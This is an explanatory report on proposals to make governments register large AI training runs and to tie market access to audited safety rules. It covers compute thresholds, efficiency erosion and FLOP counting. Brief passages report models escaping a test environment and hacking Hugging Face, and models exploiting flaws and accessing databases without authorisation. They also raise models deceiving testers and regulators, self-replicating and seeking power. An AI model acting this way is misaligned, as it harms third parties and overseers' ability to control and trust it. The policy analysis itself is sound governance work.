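# Notifying governments of large AI training runs and tying market access to audited safety standards

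## The two proposals and the terms they use

Notification of large training runs and audited market access are two linked proposals for governing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Under the first, a developer that plans to build a model using more than a set amount of computation must tell its government. Under the second, an international body audits each country's AI safety rules, and other countries keep their markets open only to countries whose rules pass. A group of Chinese and Western scientists combined the two in a public statement in March 2024. Parts of this plan have since appeared in laws and diplomatic appeals, but no government has adopted both proposals.

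### The Beijing and Venice statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang began in October 2023. Its second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known as the Beijing statement. The signatories asked governments to immediately set up domestic registration for AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a model) or capability. They also wanted access to global markets to depend on whether a country's regulations meet global standards, "as determined by an international audit".

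The signatories listed by IDAIS include Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell also signed, along with Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield. Signatories from Chinese companies included Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The text is not binding on any state. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account, the scientists took it to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The account records no commitment from them.

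The rules that countries would have to adopt had a definite purpose, which was to stop AI systems from crossing five red lines:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
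- Assisting weapon development: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

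The other four lines depend on the one on deception, because a regulator who misjudges a model cannot tell whether it is near any of them. None of the five mentions the size of a training run. A compute threshold only identifies models that someone must then examine more closely. Some of the conduct in question has already occurred. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and accessed external databases without authorisation. Whether any such incident crossed the line on cyberattacks depends on the harm it did.

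At its first meeting, near Oxford, IDAIS (2023) had already called for mandatory registration of the creation, sale or use of models above a capability threshold, to give governments "currently missing visibility" into emerging risks. The Beijing text added training runs and compute. This allows registration before a model is trained, because a developer has to plan the computation in advance, while nobody can measure a model's capability until it exists. The Oxford text did not mention markets.

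The Beijing signatories gave the market-access proposal one sentence. They did not say who would do the auditing, what a country would have to show to pass, or which goods or services a failing country would lose the right to sell. Six months later, in Venice, the group filled in some of these details. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together. The body would work with them to develop and audit safety regulations across jurisdictions, and would ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure and "tripwires" (agreed warning signs that set off a response). Over time it could also set standards and use technical methods to verify that states apply them. States could then enforce the standards on one another through incentives and penalties, "such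 as conditioning access to markets on compliance with global standards".

The Beijing text presented the market-access condition as something that should happen, while the Venice text gave it as one example of a penalty that states might choose. The timing of the audit also seems to have been unsettled. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's article in Noema Magazine after the meeting, prints a version of the recommendations that refers to the "eventual auditing" of national rules, but the word "eventual" does not appear in the consensus statement. This small difference suggests that at least some of those involved thought of country audits as a later stage.

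The Venice signatories also wanted research into methods for states to check each other's claims, including "declarations of significant training runs". A company's notice to its own government would then become something that government vouches for to another state.

It is hard to judge how much influence the statements have had. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' summary of the Venice meeting, quotes Zhang as saying that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the statements in making policy, but Zhang helped to found the dialogues and the quotation gives no example. The group has since moved on to AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, the subjects of its fifth meeting, in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

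### Training runs and how to measure them

The AI models at issue each consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In training, computers find these numbers by processing an enormous amount of data and correcting them a little at a time. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially changes one.

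Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across a large share of the written material its developer can gather, and the training process slightly adjusts the model's parameters after each error. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage fluently but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Post-training is all the training that follows, including fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as mathematical problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to a good score. Both stages use computation and can make a model more capable, so a law that counted only pretraining would leave out some of the training it was meant to cover.

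The unit of size for a training run is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these steps a machine performs each second.

Totals for large models are written as powers of ten. 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. One H100 would need about 10^11 seconds, or 3,200 years, to complete 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand of them working together at full speed would need about 116 days, or less than 12 days for 10^25 FLOP. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

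A notification threshold is the level, usually of training compute, above which a developer must tell a government about a training run. It is aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, which keeps rising. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, describes "frontier" as a label whose meaning changes over time but which lawmakers have defined by compute, at 10^25 FLOP in European Union law and 10^26 in California and New York.

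An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can copy it, run it and train it further. Governments have no practical way to recall the copies. IDAIS already took this into account at Oxford, where its request for registration extended to open-source copies and derivatives.

### How notification, audit and market access fit together

For example, a company in country A that plans a training run of 10^26 FLOP would send A's safety authority a notice describing the run. The notice by itself only makes the authority aware of the run. Officials may then do nothing or, if A's law allows, demand tests, impose conditions or order the company to stop.

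Countries B and C cannot see from outside which of these happened, but a dangerous model trained in A could still harm them, so the audit is for their benefit. Inspectors from an international body would check whether A's rules meet the common standard and whether A's officials enforce them. The notices would be useful evidence, since an inspector could pick a declared run and ask what the authority did about it. The country as a whole would pass or fail. Robert Trager, who signed at both Beijing and Venice, and his co-authors call this arrangement jurisdictional certification. If A failed, B and C would shut out its AI products and services, or withhold inputs such as chips.

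Removing any one part would make the others much less effective. Without an audit, B and C would have to take A's word. Without a market measure, A could fail the audit and suffer only some damage to its reputation. In a country without a notification duty, auditors would have little to examine, because the authority itself might not know what companies were training.

The Beijing signatories described this arrangement as "effectively preventing development and deployment" of systems that cross the red lines. The reasoning is fairly strong for deployment, since companies that cannot sell abroad lose revenue and can be expected to press their government to comply. It is weaker for development, because a company or an army that trains a model for its own use has nothing to sell and loses little when markets close, and a country with a very large home market can bear exclusion better than one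 with a small market. The arrangement also assumes that companies send honest notices, or that somebody can find the runs they leave out.

### Licences, caps and company frameworks

A duty to notify leaves the decision to train with the company. Once it has sent the notice and waited out any period the law prescribes, it may go ahead unless the government uses some other power to stop it. Under licensing, the company may not proceed until the government approves. The MONITOR Act, which US senator Adam Schiff introduced around the start of December 2026, is a licensing bill. It would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A licence could also be required earlier, before the training run begins.

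A cap limits how much computation a run may use, or how fast capabilities may grow, even if the developer has given notice and has a good safety record. The closest current American proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to stay within limits on capability growth or on the inputs to frontier development. A cap that covered every leading company and country would need far more technical and administrative infrastructure than a filing system. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace progress across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

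Unlike a notice, a company safety framework sets out in general terms how a developer tests its models and what it will do if a test goes badly. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, builds on these frameworks. Ziosi describes the law's approach as "trust but verify": companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies have powers to check their claims. Even a thorough framework may not show whether the company will start a large run next month. A notice gives officials that information, though it may contain very little about safety.

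The IDAIS signatories wanted more than notification. In Beijing, they said developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines. In Venice, IDAIS suggested that states could require independent experts to approve a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) before further training or deployment of models past an early-warning level of capability. Such approval would effectively be a licence. A government that adopted only notification would gain the visibility the scientists asked for but still lack what the Beijing text calls "levers" over dangerous models.

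### What exists in December 2026

The European Union and some American states have compute thresholds in force or enacted. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states, California, New York and Illinois, with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. No international body audits countries' AI safety rules, so no country makes access to its market depend on such an audit. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked members of the United Nations to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The audits now planned are of companies. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House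 to hire external auditors by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

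## Where to set the notification threshold

Thresholds in current laws and proposals run from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold range. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), an article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, finds no strong technical basis for the current legal definitions. When the Biden administration first wrote 10^26 into an executive order in October 2023, no model on the market had reached it. The figure separated future models from existing ones, but nobody had shown that models became dangerous at that level of compute.

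### Thresholds in law and in proposals

The lowest thresholds are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The draft would require developers to report training runs in a middle band to a new international agency, and would ban larger runs. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would turn national AI safety institutes into licensing authorities. The other rows in the table are laws, bills and a revoked order.

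| Training compute (FLOP) | Law or proposal | Date | Legal status | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 to 10^24 | MIRI treaty draft | November 2025 | Proposal | Report to an international agency before the run starts |
| Above 10^23, post-training only | MIRI treaty draft | November 2025 | Proposal | Ban |
| Above 10^24 | MIRI treaty draft | November 2025 | Proposal | Ban |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | June 2024 | In force | Presumption that the model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties |
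| 10^25 | ControlAI plan | Undated | Proposal | Licence to train |
| 10^25 | Anthropic's draft federal bill | October 2026 | Circulating in Congress | Regulation as a frontier model |
| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Report to the federal government |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | September 2025 | In force | Transparency duties, with stricter ones for developers above $500 million in revenue |
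| 10^26 | New York's RAISE Act | Amended March 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties close to California's |
| 10^26 | Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | The same definition, with independent audits from 2028 |
| 10^26 | Great American AI Act | 2026 | Discussion draft in the US House | A federal definition of a frontier model |

Executive Order 14110 also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Such models can be small and still help someone design a pathogen. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the threshold to a presidential decree. The science ministry's 2025 draft decree set it at 10^26.

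The MIRI draft has a separate limit for post-training because models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP already exist, some of them with open weights. With a single limit, a developer could download one of the open-weight models and use almost 10^24 FLOP to improve it.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, gives the fullest defence of training compute as a trigger for regulation. Every developer needs compute to train a model. Because compute is measured as a number, a company and a regulator don't have to agree on what "advanced" means, though they may still dispute the arithmetic. Developers already plan how much compute they will use before training, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards.

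Compute is also expensive, so a threshold can leave out universities, individuals and most small companies. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent and spends 40% of its capacity on useful work, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs roughly $14,000, one of 10^24 about $1.4 million, one of 10^25 about $14 million and one of 10^26 about $140 million. These figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments, and newer chips do the same work for less. A graduate student with a grant could reach the bottom of MIRI's reporting band, while a run of 10^26 FLOP would still require a large corporate investment.

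The link between compute and danger is looser. Researchers have found "scaling laws" under which a model's loss, or error in predicting text, falls fairly smoothly as training compute, data and parameters increase, so developers can forecast the improvement. Particular abilities are harder to forecast. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its early models scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Other abilities appeared at different amounts of compute.

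Some researchers reply that such jumps come from the way tests are scored. If a test gives no credit for a nearly correct sum, steady improvement looks like a sudden leap. That may well explain the jumps, but it doesn't help a regulator much, since a nearly correct recipe for a pathogen is also far less dangerous than a correct one. Officials can therefore use compute to predict fairly well which models will be generally strong, but much less reliably which will have a given dangerous ability. The journal article treats a compute threshold as a first filter and recommends having some way to update it.

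### How many models each line catches

Most leading developers do not publish their training compute, so counts depend on outside estimates. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. The Center for Data Innovation, drawing on Epoch's data, lists xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first above 10^26. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted only a few models above that level, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to exceed it soon.

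Epoch projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A 2025 forecast by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, is broadly consistent. They expected 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25. Both projections assume that developers keep using more compute for each model, as they did between 2010 and May 2024, when the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year. The Center for Data Innovation objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will cover a couple of hundred.

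A government office could handle two hundred notices, but two hundred full safety audits might overwhelm it, at least at first. MIRI's reporting band would produce far more notices than either of the higher thresholds. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and a run of that size now costs around $400,000 at the prices assumed above.

### How algorithmic efficiency wears the line away

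A threshold measures training compute, but what matters for safety is the capability that a given amount of compute produces, which keeps increasing. Researchers improve algorithmic efficiency by finding better training methods, model designs or ways to use data, so a given capability takes less compute to reach. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a capability that needs *C* FLOP today will need *C*/*g*^*t* FLOP after *t* years.

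Estimates of *g* vary widely. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses an older figure, a doubling every 16 months, to argue that California's fixed threshold will correspond less and less to the capability it was meant to capture. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts the doubling time at nine months. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. The table applies each rate to a capability that initially needs 10^26 FLOP.

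| Rate of improvement | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.4 years |
| Doubling every 9 months | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 years |
| Sixfold a year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

At the sixfold rate, developers could train a model below the European threshold that is as capable as one that had just crossed California's threshold about 15 months earlier. After two and a half years, the compute needed to match that earlier model would be close to the level at which MIRI's draft changes from reporting to a ban. Even at the slowest rate, a fixed threshold would lose much of its original meaning within one legislative term.

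How much this erosion matters depends on what the threshold is for. If a government wants to know about every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as efficiency improves, because the dangerous level of capability stays fixed. If it mainly wants early warning of abilities that no model has had before, the threshold should stay near the largest current runs and may even have to rise. Defenders of compute thresholds usually have early warning in mind. They argue that new capabilities appear first in the most expensive models and spread to cheaper ones later, so watching the largest runs gives officials time to prepare defences. This is a reasonable answer to the erosion objection, as long as new capabilities do appear first above the threshold.

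### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, provided evidence against that assumption. He wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, but still described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. If outsiders have similarly overestimated other companies' compute, fewer models exceed 10^26 FLOP than the published counts suggest.

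The next day backslashN, a user of the forum LessWrong, noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that many of the models had used "considerably less" than 10^26, and that according to a clarification on X the total included post-training. Plans for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters assume that unmonitored ones are too small to matter, and backslashN suggested that this might already be untrue. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covered only most of the year's Claude models. Nesov guessed that the largest, in the Mythos and Fable lines, had used more, in which case the most dangerous capabilities might still take a very large run. Kaplan's statement does not rule that out, and it does not show how many of the models were above the European threshold of 10^25.

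A rule that applies model by model gives a bad result either way. Under a 10^26 notification threshold, Anthropic would not have had to notify the government of most of its 2026 models, although it is one of the two or three companies such a rule is mainly meant to cover.

A rule that applies to developers rather than individual runs could work better. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, so one large run is enough to bring a company under the law. A notification rule could use the same test and require the company to declare its later runs, including smaller ones. If Nesov is right about the largest Claude models, Anthropic would have had to declare the others as well. The benefit depends on covering the smaller runs, because a law that identifies companies by their largest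 model but regulates only models above the threshold would still miss them.

This approach cannot reach a developer whose models all fall below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose latest models in October 2025 fell below California's threshold. CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricks that make a model ignore its instructions or safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

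Even for a company the law covers, the size of a training run is only one of the conditions that determine what officials are told. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

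### Reasoning at run time and distillation

Two further developments separate capability from training compute, and neither depends on better training algorithms in the usual sense.

Newer models can reason at length before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems the longer they reason. This reasoning happens after training has ended, so it doesn't add to a model's training compute. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ widely in what they can do, and an operator can make a model more capable by letting it reason longer, without starting a run that anyone would have to declare. Across all users, the compute used to answer questions can exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Counting it toward the threshold would be a mistake, though, because the total would then depend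 more on how much a model is used than on how capable it is.

Distillation creates a different gap, because a small model trained to imitate a large one's outputs inherits much of its behaviour at a fraction of the cost. The Center for Data Innovation lists several related methods, including quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely, and pruning, which removes the parameters that matter least. If the company that owns the large model does the distilling, a rule that applies per developer can cover both models. An outsider who collects the outputs through an ordinary customer account may never come near a threshold. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the legislature removed that provision in March 2026 when it adopted California's definition. The EU's definition partly covers distilled models, because it counts compute used to generate artificial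 training data.

### Small developers and the attack on 10^25

Efficiency gains and distillation are arguments for a lower threshold. The main argument against lowering it is that it would cover companies nobody considers dangerous. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this objection in October 2026 to a bill Anthropic had drafted that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

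The objection is largely about the future, and the number of companies able to cross the line will grow. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which most start-ups can't afford but one that has raised $50 million could, and the cost falls every year as chips improve. The claim that the threshold will eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley" is much harder to defend, because the typical AI start-up builds on a model that another company has trained. It may fine-tune that model, but fine-tuning uses far less compute than pretraining. Such a company would come near 10^25 FLOP only if the law's counting rules added the original developer's compute to its own.

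Supporters of compute thresholds reply that small firms are better off with them than with the alternatives. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* presents the exemption of small companies and academics as one of the method's main advantages. A law that covered every model with "dangerous capabilities" would require even a tiny developer to find out whether its model had any. The EU also lets a developer above its 10^25 threshold avoid the extra duties by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

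To avoid burdening start-ups, a legislative committee added a $100 million revenue test to the compute test in California's SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The final law raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. Developers that meet only the compute test have lighter duties, mainly to publish a high-level transparency report. But the legislature found in *California SB 53 September 2025* that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. In November 2026 the state's review recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

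Lowering the threshold to answer the first objection makes the second one stronger. Suppose a regulator starts at 10^26 and divides the threshold by six every year to keep up with Ho and colleagues' estimate. At constant chip prices, the cheapest run above the threshold would cost about $140 million at the start, $23 million a year later and less than $4 million after two years. By then the rule would cover many of the firms that Sacks wants to protect, because they would be able to train what only the largest companies could train two years before. No choice of threshold avoids this problem, so the sensible response is to attach different requirements to different thresholds. A short notice costs a start-up very little, so a low threshold for notices is easy to justify, while licences, audits and published safety frameworks can begin at a higher one. The MIRI draft and SB 53 both have tiers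 of this kind, although they set them very differently.

### Other triggers

A government could use a different trigger or combine several. If developers must notify the government before training, the most important property of a trigger is that they can tell in advance whether the duty applies to them.

| Trigger | Known before training starts? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Efficient and distilled models, and reasoning at run time |
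| Capability tests | No, only a forecast | The model already exists when the result arrives |
| Pretraining loss | Partly, by forecasting from earlier runs | Improvements from reinforcement learning |
| Developer's revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | New laboratories and government projects |
| Cost of the run | Yes, from the budget | Larger runs escape as compute gets cheaper |
| Size of the computing cluster | Yes, once somebody plans or builds it | Runs spread over several sites |
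| Compute line revised on a schedule | Yes, if the regulator publishes it in advance | Errors in the estimate of efficiency |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what governments care about. The Center for Data Innovation wants the US Congress to have a federal agency develop and regularly update a definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks. EU law already defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. Capability tests are a better trigger than compute for examining a finished model, but they cannot trigger a notice before training. They can also understate what a model can do, either because the testers did not draw out its full ability or because the model deceived them.

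Pretraining loss has attracted interest because it reflects efficiency gains that a FLOP count misses. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but pointed out that loss measures only the pretrained model. It does not reflect skills added by reinforcement learning, such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Loss also depends on the text the model predicts, so a regulator would need a common test text that no company had trained on.

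Revenue is easy to verify but doesn't measure any particular training run. A well-funded new laboratory may have no sales, and a military programme has none. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot initiative, tries to address this with other measures of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending and more than 500 employees in AI work. All of these are available before a run begins, but they would also cover large companies that train nothing near the frontier.

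A test based on the cost of a run is more precise about the run but becomes looser over time. California's vetoed 2024 bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a large model only if the fine-tuning exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. New York's law at first had a floor of $100 million in compute costs, which the 2026 amendments removed. A fixed sum buys more FLOP every year, so a cost floor lets steadily larger runs go undeclared, at a time when efficiency gains already let developers do more with each FLOP.

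A threshold based on cluster size is more useful for finding undeclared runs than for deciding who has to declare them. It puts the duty on whoever runs the data centre instead of the developer. ControlAI would require a licence for data centres and cloud providers above 10^17 FLOP/s, the equivalent of about a hundred H100 chips. A facility of that size would need more than three years at full speed to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, so the requirement would cover operators that could not complete a licensable run alone in any reasonable time. This helps catch developers who split a run among several sites, but it also covers a great many facilities that only run finished models for customers.

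Revising a compute threshold on a schedule keeps its advantages and directly addresses its erosion. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and the AI Act lists algorithmic and hardware efficiency as reasons to do so. California's process is slower because its Department of Technology, which must review the definitions every year from 2027, can only recommend changes to the legislature. Capabilities become six times cheaper to reach each year, so a change that spends a year in committee is out of date when it passes. Under the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical secretariat could change the limits.

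A revised threshold could also track the size of the largest training run instead of falling. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, and forecast that it would cover a stable 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. Regulators would need to know the size of the largest run. Companies keep that secret, and according to Kaplan, outsiders overestimate it, but the notices would give regulators the figure.

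A threshold that combines several conditions has to specify whether a developer must meet all of them or only one. California's strictest tier requires both large compute and large revenue, which keeps small firms out but also lets a rich laboratory without sales avoid the heavier duties. For notification alone, it would be better to require a filing if a run exceeds the general compute threshold, or if the run is sizeable and the company has crossed that threshold before. Developers would know whether either condition applied before training started. Anthropic or OpenAI would have to declare a run of 10^24 FLOP, but a start-up training its first model of that size would not. The rule would still miss a newcomer that reaches the frontier with little compute or by distilling somebody else's model, and officials would have to rely on tests of the finished model to find it.

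## How to count the computation in a training run

Developers calculate the size of a training run either from the model's design and the amount of training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Both calculations are simple multiplications, but deciding which computation belongs to the run is harder. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, found no standard method that covers different model designs and ways of training.

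### The two standard methods

The first method uses the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model processes.

The 6 comes from the two steps in which a model learns from each token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, and each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training process works out how to correct the model by calculating how the error depends on each parameter and on the signal that parameter received from the previous layer. Each of these two calculations takes another multiplication and addition per parameter, which makes 4 FLOP. Correcting the parameters adds very little computation because it happens only once for a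 large batch of tokens.

A token counts every time the model trains on it. In an example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model trains on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion training tokens.

The formula works for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that for these models, P should include only the parameters that are active for a given token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them on each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The correct count is 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 9 × 10^25, which is twenty times as much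 and would wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

The formula also omits some computation that grows with the length of text a model handles at once. The Commission treats this computation as negligible if the model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in that text. Practically every model meets this condition, since language models have billions of parameters and a twelfth of a million tokens is only about 83,000. The omitted computation can still be large for very long texts.

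The second method uses the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s and U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieve on average.

An older published model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens can illustrate both. The first method gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

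For the second, assume 16,000 chips with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, running for 70 days (about 6.05 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

16,000 × (6.05 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two results differ by about 2%. A run of this size is above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act, ControlAI's plan and Anthropic's draft bill, and far above the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. It is well below the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

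The second method is less reliable when somebody has to guess the utilisation. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs, which would put the example between 2.9 × 10^25 and 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch prefers to count operations when it has the necessary details. Outsiders often lack those details, and even the estimates that Epoch labels "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three.

A developer can measure its own utilisation, but has to correct for repeated work. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. The Commission leaves this recomputation out of the total. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of counting principles from an industry body of large AI developers, also leaves it out.

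### Post-training, synthetic data and distillation

The most detailed official counting rules are in an annex to guidelines that the European Commission published on 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* mentions no later revision. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to 2026 but describes no change in how to count.

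The general rule for the 10^25 threshold is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (model-generated training data). Erben and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which compute counts unless it falls under a specific listed exception.

The general rule in the guidelines covers reinforcement learning, although they do not mention it. The model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token to generate attempts at a task, and about 6 to learn from some of them. The Commission would presumably count the unused attempts too, because it counts rejected synthetic data. It does not count the training of reward models, the separate models that score the attempts.

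Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, criticises compute counts that omit reward models, which can take a lot of compute and strongly affect what the main model learns. It also argues that a FLOP spent on training a model to reason often adds more capability than one spent on pretraining, although a plain sum of FLOP counts them equally. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, while GPT-4o, probably the model it was built from, scored 48%. Epoch estimates the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer, so the comparison overstates the effect of the training.

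Generating synthetic data can also account for a sizeable part of the total computation. Epoch estimates that generating it for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25% as much compute as pretraining the model, and describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme case. Executive Order 14110 did not count this computation. Under the European Commission's rules, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100.

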